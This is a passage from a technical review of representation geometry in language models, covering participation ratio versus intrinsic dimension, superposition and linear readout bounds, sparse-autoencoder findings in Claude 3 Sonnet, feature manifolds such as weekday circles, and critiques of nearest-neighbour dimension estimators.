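Choose m = 10,000 random directions of length 1 in a space with D = 1,000. For each input, pick k = 20 of them at random, give each a random strength with mean 0 and variance 1, and add them up:

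h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₂₀w₂₀.

Each direction is active in a share k/m of the inputs, so the covariance matrix is k/m times the sum of all the products wᵢwᵢᵀ. Its eigenvalues add up to k, because each activation contains 20 strengths of variance 1. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is (k/m)² times the sum of the squared overlaps between all pairs of directions, including each direction with itself. A direction's overlap with itself is 1, and its squared overlap with any other random direction averages 1/D. That gives

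Σλ² ≈ (k/m)² · (m + m²/D),

and therefore

PR ≈ k² / Σλ² = 1 / (1/m + 1/D) = D / (1 + D/m) = 1,000 / 1.1 ≈ 909.

The 99% PCA dimension is about 980, but every activation lies on a flat 20-dimensional piece, the set of all points that its 20 active directions can reach. The effective dimension is about 45 times the intrinsic dimension, even though nothing in the example is curved.

A nearest-neighbour estimator would not find the dimension of 20, however. There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 features out of 10,000, and each choice gives a different flat piece. A sample of 10,000 activations contains about 50 million pairs, so the chance that even one pair shares a piece is about 1 in 10⁵⁴. Of these pairs, 96% have no active feature in common. A typical activation shares two or more features with about seven others in the sample, and usually does not share three with any.

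Instead, the estimator mostly measures the spread of the activations' lengths. Two unrelated activations are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared lengths. The nearest neighbour of almost any point is therefore one of the few short activations. If the strengths follow a normal distribution, a typical pair is 6.3 units apart, the nearest neighbour is about 4.9 away, and the second-nearest is about 1% further. A rough calculation puts the TwoNN estimate at around 90, which matches neither the 20 dimensions of a piece nor the 909 of the cloud. ID estimates on real activations seem to follow the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which raises the same doubt about what they measure.

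Language models differ from this example in ways that could help the estimator. Real features occur together much more often than random ones (text about the Golden Gate Bridge is often also about San Francisco), so the number of combinations that actually occur must be far smaller than 10⁶¹, though nobody knows by how much.

The formula has an awkward consequence for the distributed-code reading. Once the features far outnumber D, PR is close to D and no longer depends on their number. It also assumes that every feature contributes the same variance. If the variances differ, the m in the formula becomes the participation ratio of the features' own variances, which can be tiny. Templeton and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the frequencies of concepts in their data follow Zipf's law, in which the nth most common item is about 1/n as common as the first. If features vary in proportion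 to their frequency, the same calculation gives:

| Number of features | Variance of the features | PR when D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | equal | 500 |
| 10,000 | equal | 909 |
| 1,000,000 | equal | 999 |
| 10,000 | falling as 1/n | 55 |
| 1,000,000 | falling as 1/n | 112 |

A million features can produce a lower participation ratio (PR) than a thousand, and pure Gaussian noise, which has no features, gives a PR of 1,000. High effective dimension is compatible with a distributed code, but it doesn't show how many features there are. A low PR, such as the one Lee and colleagues found, does not rule out a distributed code.

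### How many features a linear readout can recover

A distributed code is useful to a model only if later layers can read the features back out, which they do mostly by taking weighted sums of the activation's coordinates. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that earlier work often merged. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value. Linear accessibility means that a fixed probe recovers each value to within an error ε.

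Suppose the feature values are z₁ to z_m, at most k of them nonzero and each between −1 and 1. A probe b for feature i, applied to an activation, returns

z₁⟨b, w₁⟩ + z₂⟨b, w₂⟩ + … + z_m⟨b, w_m⟩,

where ⟨b, w⟩ is the overlap between the probe and a feature direction. The term for feature i itself is the signal and the rest is interference. If every unwanted overlap is smaller than ε/k, the interference from k features can never exceed ε. Random directions have overlaps this small, with high probability, once D is around k² log m, ignoring constants that depend on ε.

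Garg and colleagues also prove that no arrangement of probes and directions does much better. The table of overlaps between all probes and all directions has rank at most D, and a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have some large entries elsewhere. They apply this to every large subset of features to show that some probe overlaps substantially with many directions, and that enough of those overlaps have the same sign to add up. The width must therefore be at least about (k²/log k) · log(m/k). Classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, show that a much smaller width, about k log(m/k), is enough when the decoder can be nonlinear.

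The total number of features m appears only inside a logarithm, so m can grow exponentially with the width. The width required depends mainly on how many features are active at the same time.

The k² applies when the probe has to work for every possible combination of active features, including the worst one. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks instead for success with high probability on any one combination, over the random choice of directions. Without noise, a width of

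D ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

is enough to keep the largest interference below ε, except with probability δ. This grows with k instead of k².

In the sparse-code example, interference is usually much smaller than in the worst case. Suppose all 20 active features have a strength of 1 or −1 and each feature's own direction is its probe. The interference on any one probe is typically about √(20/1,000), or 0.14. The largest of the 9,980 readings for inactive features is usually about 0.55, and the weakest of the 20 active ones about 0.74, so a threshold between them usually picks out the right features. In the worst case, the 20 active features are those that overlap most with some inactive feature, and their signs make the overlaps add up, so that inactive feature reads about 2. Vompa's formula is conservative here, giving about 2,300 dimensions at ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%, more than twice the 1,000 that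 usually suffice.

Whether a feature is linearly readable depends on how the probe is scored. If the features are uncorrelated, the shares of their variance that the best linear decoder explains sum to at most D, the number of dimensions. With ten times as many features as dimensions, the average share is at most 10%. A probe scored by explained variance would then do badly on nearly every feature, though a threshold on the same probe finds the active ones.

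The theory also casts some doubt on large feature counts. Templeton and colleagues found that fewer than 300 directions were active per token on average in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that about 12 million directions in their largest dictionary fired at least occasionally. Anthropic has not published the model's width. If it is D = 4,096, then 300 equally strong features with random directions would typically cause interference of about √(300/4,096), or 0.27, on each probe. The largest of 12 million such readings would be about 1.5, above the reading of 1 from an active feature.

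Spreading the directions out more evenly would not help much, because random directions already come close to Shi and colleagues' lower bound on the total squared overlap between directions. So if the SAE's numbers are right, something else must make the features readable. A few strong features might dominate each token, or the model might keep features that often occur together at wider angles. Its later layers might also combine several steps into a nonlinear readout. Alternatively, many of the 12 million directions may not be separate features.

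### What sparse autoencoders found in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known evidence for many readable directions is Templeton and colleagues' study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which examined what made individual SAE directions fire. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, including the first sentence of its Wikipedia article in several languages, and to pictures of the bridge, even though they had trained the SAE only on text. Another responded to code errors, such as misspelled variable names, division by zero and array overflows, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose.

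These directions differ from the model's own neurons. In a random sample of directions from the smallest SAE, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with the activity of any neuron in an earlier layer. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, described 100 random directions and 100 random neurons, then used the descriptions to predict when each would fire. Its predictions were much more accurate for the directions.

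If the bridge direction fires on English, Japanese and Russian text alike, then the topic and language of a passage vary at least partly separately, as they would in a distributed code. Topic and language could also be two of the few coordinates of a smooth surface. But if enough unrelated properties combine this freely, the surface would need too many coordinates to be low-dimensional.

The larger dictionaries found directions for more concepts. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found directions for only about 60% of them in the 34-million-feature SAE. Concepts that occur more often in training text were more likely to have their own direction. A concept became more likely than not to have one at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live directions. If that pattern holds, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary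 with about a billion live directions. Templeton and colleagues think the number of directions they found is quite likely orders of magnitude short of the total.

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) draws the strongest conclusion from these results. It argues that because Sonnet's width is far smaller than the number of recovered directions, the directions "must necessarily be arranged near-orthogonally", so superposition is an observed property of trained models. The paper then estimates how many nearly perpendicular directions a model can hold. This capacity is exponentially sensitive to the tolerance for overlap, which the paper sets at the mean plus two standard deviations of the cosine similarity between pairs of the model's token embeddings. Across dozens of open models, the tolerance is below 0.1 for most of the wider ones and above 0.2 for a second group, mostly models that use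 the same matrix for input and output tokens.

More than D directions in D dimensions must overlap somewhat, but they don't have to be nearly perpendicular. They can also bunch together. Templeton and colleagues found that a single "San Francisco" direction in their smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, all close to one another. The number of directions depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers choose, so it is a poor measure of how many features the model has.

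### Why readable directions may not be separate features

The winding curve shows how the argument can fail. In its version with 500 frequencies, a single angle t fixes all 1,000 coordinates. If we mark 1,001 evenly spaced points along the loop, each has a squared length of 500 and any two have an inner product of exactly −½, so the points are almost perpendicular to one another. A probe that uses one of these points as its direction outputs 500 at that point, −½ at the other 1,000, and a small value anywhere far from it along the loop.

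An SAE trained on this curve could learn about a thousand directions, each firing on one short stretch of the loop, with only a few firing at once. Each direction would have a clear description, such as "t is near 1.3". By the usual tests, the curve would look like a sparse code with a thousand interpretable features, though only t varies. Unlike independent features in a sparse code, features from opposite sides of the loop would never fire together.

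Finding many directions with clear meanings isn't enough to tell these cases apart; we also need to look at which directions occur together. The bridge direction's firing across languages is a start, but it concerns one direction and one kind of combination. Templeton and colleagues find superposition a useful theory but write that it "still isn't that tested", and they consider it quite plausible that some features are curved and have several dimensions.

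SAEs can also score well for reasons that have little to do with the model's features. Shi and colleagues report that when Korznikov and co-workers kept SAE directions close to their random starting values, the SAEs still scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Passing those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's own directions. Shi and colleagues distinguish several claims that are often conflated, including that a decoder can read a feature's value, that a method has found the feature's actual direction, and that the model uses it. The first claim does not imply the others.

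Barez and colleagues make a related objection. They argue that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis and that dictionary-learning methods can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition. They add that a neuron that responds to several unrelated things doesn't prove superposition either, citing Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that such neurons can arise when there are no more features than neurons.

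Templeton and colleagues changed the activations as well as reading them. When they held the bridge direction at ten times its highest normal value, Claude identified itself as the bridge. With the code-error direction at three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for a correct program, and at minus five times, it predicted the output of a faulty program as if the fault were not there. Directions from simple probes built on a few contrasting examples mostly failed to steer the model in the same cases.

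These interventions show that the directions affect what the model does, which a probe cannot show. But the two readings make different predictions only for moderate pushes, and these interventions used three to ten times the normal maximum, far outside the range of ordinary activations.

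## A third view: many small manifolds added together

In the third view, each feature has its own small manifold, such as a circle for weekdays or a curve for numbers. "Monday" and "Tuesday" are two positions on the weekday circle, not separate features with their own directions. An activation is the sum of one point from each of the few manifolds that apply to the current input. The model can combine directions from different features freely, as in a distributed code, but the directions within each feature depend on one another, as on a manifold.

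### The sum-of-manifolds model

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write an activation as

h = S₁f₁ + S₂f₂ + … + S_m f_m.

Here fᵢ is a list of nᵢ numbers that gives the state of feature i on the current input, and Sᵢ is a D × nᵢ matrix that maps them into activation space. Feature i is active with a small probability pᵢ, and otherwise fᵢ is zero. If every nᵢ is 1, the model is an ordinary distributed code.

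Michaud and colleagues call nᵢ the feature's dimension. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish it from the intrinsic dimension dᵢ of the manifold. A circle has d = 1 and n = 2, while the winding curve with 50 frequencies has d = 1 and n = 100. In their version of the model, superposition begins when the nᵢ add up to more than D.

The model predicts that the local dimension is the sum of dᵢ over the active features, because each can move along its own manifold as long as the same features stay active. The effective dimension depends on all the features, active or not, as in the sparse code.

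Suppose D = 1,000 and there are 2,000 features, each a closed curve that winds evenly through 10 random directions, and each input activates 20 of them. The local dimension is 20. The features have 20,000 directions in total, and putting this number into the formula from the sparse-code example gives a participation ratio of 1 / (1/20,000 + 1/1,000), or about 952. Two other models produce nearly the same gap:

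| Model of the activations, D = 1,000 | Local dimension | Directions covered while the same features stay active | PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 20-dimensional manifold that winds evenly through the whole space | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sparse code of 10,000 straight features, 20 active | 20 | 20 | 909 |
| Sum of 2,000 winding curves, 20 active | 20 | 200 | 952 |

The dimension gap doesn't distinguish these three models. They differ in how many directions the activations can vary in while the set of active features stays fixed, and that number is hard to measure without knowing the features.

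The model conflicts with some existing numbers. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs used up to 300 directions per token. If each direction were a separate feature with a smoothly varying strength, the local dimension could be as high as 300, but ID estimates for other language models are in the tens. One possible explanation is that many of the active directions belong to the same few manifolds. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary of 100 million directions found only 3 million features because a single manifold took up most of the directions, though they don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. Alternatively, the ID estimates may be too low.

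### Features that need more than one direction

Two directions that appear together could still be two separate features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. A circle is irreducible. However you rotate the axes, a point's horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one, so the two are not independent. No straight line contains a large share of the points, so the circle also doesn't split into parts that are never active together.

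Real data never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored how close each candidate comes. They took SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped dictionary elements with similar directions, and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In three of the GPT-2 groups, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, out of 1,000 by a combined irreducibility score. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

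Engels and colleagues then tested whether the models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers fitted a probe that maps the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle. They replaced that point with the point for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this moved the output towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. Two coordinates therefore carried nearly all the information about the day that the later layers used.

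When they also tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. The later layers can evidently use positions that no weekday occupies, so leaving a manifold doesn't always break the output.

GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions, about what guessing would give. A model can therefore have a circle without using it for this kind of arithmetic.

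Seven weekdays are also only seven points, and a finite set of points has dimension zero. Unless activations also fall between these points, the weekday feature adds only its strength to the local dimension. In GPT-2, this strength varies along a further direction, which turns the circle into a cone. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The activation for the early phrase was closer to Sunday and the one for the late phrase was closer to Tuesday, so the circle is at least partly continuous.

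They found few other interpretable features of this kind and couldn't say why. Such features may be rare, or most may need more than the two dimensions their tests covered. Bhalla and colleagues have since found curved arrangements for age, temperature and colour in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences that vary one concept at a time. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) found manifolds for time and place in Llama 2 7B.

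### Why a one-dimensional feature bends

A line takes up one direction, and a circle takes up only two. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, argue that bending a feature's manifold lets later layers extract more from the feature with weighted sums.

Suppose a model stores the year z as a position on a straight line. Any weighted sum of the coordinates has the form a + bz, which always rises or always falls, so a threshold on it can detect "after 1960" but not "in the 1960s". If the curve also has a coordinate proportional to z², some weighted sums peak in the middle, and a single threshold can pick out the decade. For weighted sums to produce every polynomial in z up to order p, the curve needs p + 2 dimensions, one of which only keeps every vector at the same length.

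Modell and colleagues also connect distance along the curve to distance in the concept. They assume that the cosine similarity between the unit vectors for two nearby values is a function g of the squared distance between the values, with g(0) = 1. The squared distance between unit vectors is 2 − 2 × the cosine similarity, so the vectors for two values a small distance δ apart are about √(−2g′(0)) · δ apart. Because this constant is the same everywhere, adding up small steps makes length along the curve proportional to length in the concept. In GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999, the order along the curve matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99. This supports a continuous ordering, but doesn't by itself establish the stronger claim that distances are proportional.

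Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the bending to the text instead. They start from word embeddings, which assign each word one vector based on how often it appears near other words. The inner product of two words' vectors is approximately log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ), where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the words occur together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their individual probabilities. If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, each row of the table of inner products is a shifted copy of the row above. The eigenvectors of such a table are sines and cosines. When co-occurrence decays exponentially with distance, the vector for position x on the cycle is, up to scale,

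(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …), with aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)).

Here x runs from −1 to 1, and σ is the distance over which co-occurrence falls by a factor of e. The result is the same winding curve as before, with the higher frequencies scaled down. If σ is large, the variances come in equal pairs that fall as 1/n². For a cycle with many evenly spaced values, PR is then exactly 5, and the 99% PCA dimension is about 120. If σ is a twentieth of the cycle, PR is about 20. A single concept with one degree of freedom can have an effective dimension between 5 and 20 from ordinary word statistics alone, although twelve months can span at most 11 directions.

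Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics, but embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a ring in calendar order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and their co-occurrences with the months are enough to recover the order. The ring is therefore unlikely to be an accident of a few phrases.

The two explanations are compatible, but they differ on whether the bending needs a purpose. Curves in simple word embeddings bend even though no later layers use them, so a bent curve in a language model is not evidence that the model benefits from the bending. A curve that bends more than expected from the word statistics would be better evidence for Modell and colleagues' account. Karkada and colleagues derive their formulas only for word embeddings. Language models show similar shapes, but they can also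 adjust a word's vector to its context.

### Regions instead of sums

The low local dimension also fits a model that doesn't add features at all. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions, each with a centre and a few directions of its own. They use a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model from the 1990s, which works as follows:

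1. Cluster 4 million activations and use the cluster averages as starting centres μ₁ to μ_K, where K is about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000.
2. Give each region a matrix W with ten columns, its local directions. Model an activation in region r as h = μᵣ + Wᵣz + ε, where z holds ten independent normally distributed numbers and ε is separate noise on every coordinate.
3. Adjust the centres, the directions, the noise level of each coordinate and the share of activations in each region by gradient descent, to make 100 million activations from the Pile as probable as possible.
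4. For a new activation, use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that it came from each region.
5. Estimate z within each region, and reconstruct the activation as the average of μᵣ + Wᵣz, weighted by those probabilities.

Shafran and colleagues did this at two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some regions cover a single word in different contexts. One centres on "National", and its directions separate sports leagues from congressional committees and historic registers. Others cover a broad theme, such as film genres. Of 670 regions they checked, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, which suggests that several regions can cover one larger, curved concept.

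The method fixes the number of directions per region at ten, a compromise between detail and training compute, so it does not measure local dimension. Its noise term also covers all D coordinates, so activations can vary outside those ten directions.

They tested the regions on a benchmark in which a method must find the part of an activation that holds one variable, such as the continent of a named entity. The score depends on whether changing that part changes the model's answer correctly. In the multiple-choice task, the variable is a pointer to the position of the right answer. DAS, the strongest method in the comparison, learns its directions from labelled examples for each task.

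| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | Regions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
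| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The regions beat SAEs on every task. On Gemma, using only the regions' centres barely changed the scores for continent, language and country but cut the multiple-choice score from 80 to 39. Facts about an entity seem to depend on which region the activation is in, while the answer pointer seems to depend on the activation's position within the region.

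Shafran and colleagues steered the model by moving the activation part of the way towards a region's centre, replacing h with (1 − α)h + αμ. To steer with SAEs, they added a multiple of one dictionary direction. Another language model scored the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the intended concept. The median score for centres was about double that of SAEs on Gemma and a third higher on Llama, except at layer 8 of Llama. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

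The steering result is weaker evidence for regions than it looks. Moving towards a centre partly erases the original activation, while adding a direction keeps it. The test prompt was only "I think that", which has little content to lose. A prompt with facts the model had to preserve would be a harder test of steering towards centres.

### The union of manifolds in image data

*Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown et al., 2022) tested a similar idea on images. The hypothesis is that a data set lies on several connected manifolds that don't touch and whose dimensions may differ. The standard manifold hypothesis is the special case in which all the dimensions are equal. According to the summary in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), images of the same class seem to share one connected set, images of different classes lie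 on separate sets, and the estimated ID varies by class. A single ID for the whole data set would then combine several different values.

These results concern images, not activations, and images suit the hypothesis unusually well. A handwritten digit belongs to one class, such as 3 or 8, but a sentence can be in French, mention a Monday and be set in March. With 7 weekdays, 12 months and 20 languages, a sum needs 39 parts, while covering every combination with separate regions takes 1,680. Unlike separate regions, the pieces of a sum of features share parts and meet where a feature's strength falls to zero.

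### SAEs built on subspaces

If features have several dimensions, an SAE should learn groups of directions instead of single ones. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) trained such an SAE, called SASA, on GPT-2. It has 4,096 groups of six directions and keeps the 20 strongest groups for each token. A penalty during training lets a group use fewer than six dimensions.

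One experiment compared SASA with ordinary SAEs that had the same number of directions and no more of them active. For ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries and animals, it tested whether the units that respond to a family can also be used to tell which member is present. One SASA group identified the member 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for up to six directions of the best ordinary SAE. One would expect this if each family had its own subspace.

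SASA was worse at reconstruction than ordinary SAEs. GPT-2 kept 98.7% of its prediction quality when SASA's reconstructions replaced the real activations, compared with 99.6 to 99.7% for ordinary SAEs, so the drop was three to four times as large. This may be partly because choosing 20 fixed groups of six directions is more restrictive than choosing any 120 directions. Many features may also not need a group.

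The theory behind SASA does not yet cover this case. For a known set of subspaces, a standard algorithm is guaranteed to find the s active ones if s < ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the largest overlap between unit vectors in different subspaces. With s = 20, μ must be below 0.026. But fitting 24,576 directions into GPT-2's 768 dimensions forces an overlap of at least 0.035 between some pair of groups, if every group uses all six of its directions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may still work. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof that SASA itself recovers a subspace covers only the case where one feature is present alone.

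### What the view excludes

The sum-of-manifolds model is flexible enough to fit nearly any dimension gap. It reduces to the manifold reading when there is a single feature, and to the distributed code when all features are one-dimensional. Bhalla and colleagues say they don't claim neural networks satisfy the model, and they call the word "manifold" partly convention and "partly hope".

Engels and colleagues note that any feature with several dimensions is also a sum of one-dimensional features, so their hypothesis is a stricter version of ordinary superposition. It adds that the irreducible features are independent of one another, which is unlikely to hold exactly for text because related topics often appear together. Their scores for real data measure how reducible a feature is, so the scores can't refute the hypothesis without a cut-off fixed in advance.

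Additivity is a more testable claim. Modell's 2026 definition writes an activation as a sum of one term per concept plus a term for everything else. The last term can be anything, but the weekday term may depend only on the weekday. If h(Monday, French) is the activation for a French sentence about Monday, then

h(Monday, French) − h(Tuesday, French) = h(Monday, English) − h(Tuesday, English).

If the two sides differ by more than noise, the weekday circle moves or changes shape with the language. Adding a separate feature for "weekday in French" could fix the additive model, but doing this for every language and month would turn the 39 parts back into 1,680 regions.

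## Whether nearest-neighbour estimators measure a manifold's dimension

A dimension gap is only as reliable as the intrinsic dimension (ID) estimate used to calculate it. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer argue that the usual estimators do not track the true ID of a network's activations and are not even a biased guide to it. Their case is stronger for image classifiers than for language models.

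### Underestimates in high dimensions

Schulte and Rügamer first tested TwoNN and the 20-neighbour MLE on data of known dimension. They drew 5,000 random points from a solid ball and repeated this 20 times for each dimension of the ball. Both estimates were too low, and the shortfall grew sharply as the true dimension rose. Changing the number of neighbours did not remove it. The ambient dimension hardly mattered, since a 50-dimensional ball gave about the same underestimate however many coordinates the surrounding space had.

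The cause is a shortage of points. The estimators need each point's neighbours to be close compared with the size of the whole shape. In a 50-dimensional ball, a patch with a tenth of the ball's radius has only 10⁻⁵⁰ of its volume, so 5,000 points are too few to fill the ball, and a typical nearest neighbour is about a full radius away. In 1,000 dimensions, two random points in a ball of radius 1 are usually about 1.41 apart, and a point's nearest neighbour among 5,000 is still about 1.33 away.

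For 5,000 points, a rough calculation gives a TwoNN estimate of about 33 when the true dimension is 50, about 210 when it is 1,000 and about 460 when it is 4,096. At high dimensions, the estimate grows roughly as the square root of the true dimension.

Researchers already knew about this bias, and Ansuini and colleagues treated their estimates as lower bounds. Such estimates can still rank a network's layers correctly if the bias is consistent, as it is in the calculation above, where a ball of higher dimension always gets a higher estimate. Schulte and Rügamer's main theorem is meant to rule out even ranking layers by these estimates.

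### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

The theorem concerns the pointwise dimension. Let μ(B(x, r)) be the probability that a random activation lies within distance r of the point x. The pointwise dimension at x is the limit of

log μ(B(x, r)) / log r

as r shrinks to zero. On a smooth d-dimensional surface this probability shrinks in proportion to r^d, so the limit is d. Schulte and Rügamer show that TwoNN and MLE converge to the pointwise dimension as the number of points grows without limit, and that GRIDE targets it too.

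The theorem also needs the layers to be Lipschitz. A function f is Lipschitz if it never increases the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor L. Linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, pooling, residual additions and normalisation all satisfy this. The argument for a single layer f then goes as follows:

1. Every point within ρ of x lands within Lρ of f(x).
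2. The ball of radius Lρ around f(x) therefore contains at least as much probability after the layer as the ball of radius ρ around x did before it.
3. Take logarithms and divide both sides by log(Lρ). This is negative for small ρ, so the inequality reverses. With ν for the probability after the layer,

   log ν(B(f(x), Lρ)) / log(Lρ) ≤ log μ(B(x, ρ)) / (log ρ + log L).

4. As ρ goes to zero, log ρ goes to minus infinity and log L stops mattering. The left side becomes the pointwise dimension after the layer, and the right side the dimension before it.

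This argument applies to each layer in turn, so the dimension can stay the same or fall from one layer to the next, but never rise. A layer can stretch, fold or flatten a surface, but it can't add a degree of freedom that its input lacks. The same holds if the data lie on several separate manifolds, because the argument applies at each point separately.

Yet Ansuini and colleagues found that the estimates rise through the early layers of convolutional networks. Schulte and Rügamer found the same rise when they estimated each image category separately, so mixing categories can't explain it. They also ran 10,000 passages of Wikipedia text through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They took the last token's activation at every layer and averaged GRIDE estimates over six scales, from the first and second neighbours up to the 32nd and 64th. The estimates rose in all three models, especially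 in the early layers. Since the true dimension can't rise, Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of it.

### Arbitrarily small distances and real samples

The theorem is about a limit that no finite sample reaches, so an estimate taken at a finite distance can rise without contradicting it. For example, a 20-neighbour estimate on 300 random points from a circle is about 1. If a layer maps the circle to the winding curve with 50 frequencies, the estimate rises to about 4, because 300 points are too few to trace the windings. The true dimension stays 1, and the layer is Lipschitz because it stretches distances by a few hundred times at most.

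Stretching alone can have the same effect. Suppose 10,000 activations fill a rectangle that is one unit long and a millionth of a unit wide. Nearest neighbours are typically about 0.00005 apart, so the width is too small to affect their distances, and the estimate is 1. A layer that multiplies the width by a million turns the rectangle into a square and raises the estimate to 2, although the true dimension is 2 in both cases.

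For image classifiers, then, the theorem rules out the explanation that the curves rise because early layers add degrees of freedom. These layers may magnify small variations in the photographs until the variations exceed the spacing between neighbours. That is a real change in the geometry, and it may be the one researchers care about, but its apparent size depends on the number of images and the distance scale, unlike a manifold's dimension.

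*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* tries values of k from 1 to 4,096 to find a scale at which the estimate is stable. Such a search doesn't solve the shortage of points, because even the closest neighbours are far away in a high-dimensional cloud.

*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) acknowledges research that questions whether ID estimates track what they should, but still calls ID a valuable probe of representational complexity. It examines how the estimates change with neighbourhood size and input diversity.

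### Token inputs and dimension zero

For language models, Schulte and Rügamer prove the stronger result that the true ID is exactly zero at every layer. A vocabulary has finitely many tokens, so the set of finite-length prompts is countable. A deterministic model assigns one activation to each position in each prompt, so its possible activations are countable too. Any activation that occurs therefore has some positive probability c, and a ball of any radius r around it contains probability at least c. In the definition of pointwise dimension, the numerator stays at or above log c while the denominator, log r, goes to minus infinity as r shrinks, so the ratio goes to zero.

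Schulte and Rügamer don't extend this result to images. They regard recorded pixel values, which are also discrete, as a technical approximation to light that varies continuously. Words don't approximate anything continuous, and no smooth path connects one token to another.

The proof is correct, but it makes the strict definition useless for text. A line printed as separate dots also has dimension zero, though for most purposes it is still a line. Researchers who report an ID of 20 for a language model can only mean that the activations look 20-dimensional at distances larger than the gaps between them. The theorem about layers can't refute that claim, because the dimensions it compares are all zero for text. Since the strict dimension is zero, the estimators also could not converge to a positive value of it, however much text was sampled.

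### Activations that receive context from other positions

Even without the counting argument, the theorem doesn't cover the activations in the language-model experiment. It requires each layer's activations to be a function of the previous layer's. The last token's activation isn't a function of its activation at the previous layer alone, because attention brings in information from every earlier position. Schulte and Rügamer describe this dependence but still treat the rising estimates as a contradiction.

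If every prompt ends in a full stop, the activation at the last position is identical for all prompts before the first layer, so the set of these activations has dimension zero. After one layer of attention, the activation contains information about the preceding words and so varies from prompt to prompt. If words came from a continuum, the dimension could then rise to any number that the earlier positions could supply.

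Schulte and Rügamer measured the class token in vision transformers. This extra position starts as the same learned vector for every image, so its dimension at the input is zero, and it collects information as it passes through the layers. If the theorem applied to the class token by itself, its dimension would stay zero through every layer, and the model could not distinguish any two images.

A weaker version of the theorem does hold. The activations at all positions form one long vector, and each layer is a function of that vector. Standard attention is not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs, because its outputs depend on products of activations, but Schulte and Rügamer point out that it is Lipschitz on any bounded set. The dimension of the whole sequence therefore can't rise from one layer to the next. Picking out the last position never increases distances, so the last activation has at most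 the dimension of the whole input, though its dimension can rise and fall between layers within that limit. The same is true of the averages over all positions that Valeriani and colleagues used, since a layer's average activation isn't a function of the previous layer's average.

Schulte and Rügamer suggest, as a minimum test for future estimators, that the estimate should not increase across the layers of a Lipschitz network. This is reasonable for the whole activation of a convolutional network, given enough images to resolve its small variations. But a perfect estimator would fail the test if it were applied to class tokens or last tokens.

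### Estimates that follow the spread of variance

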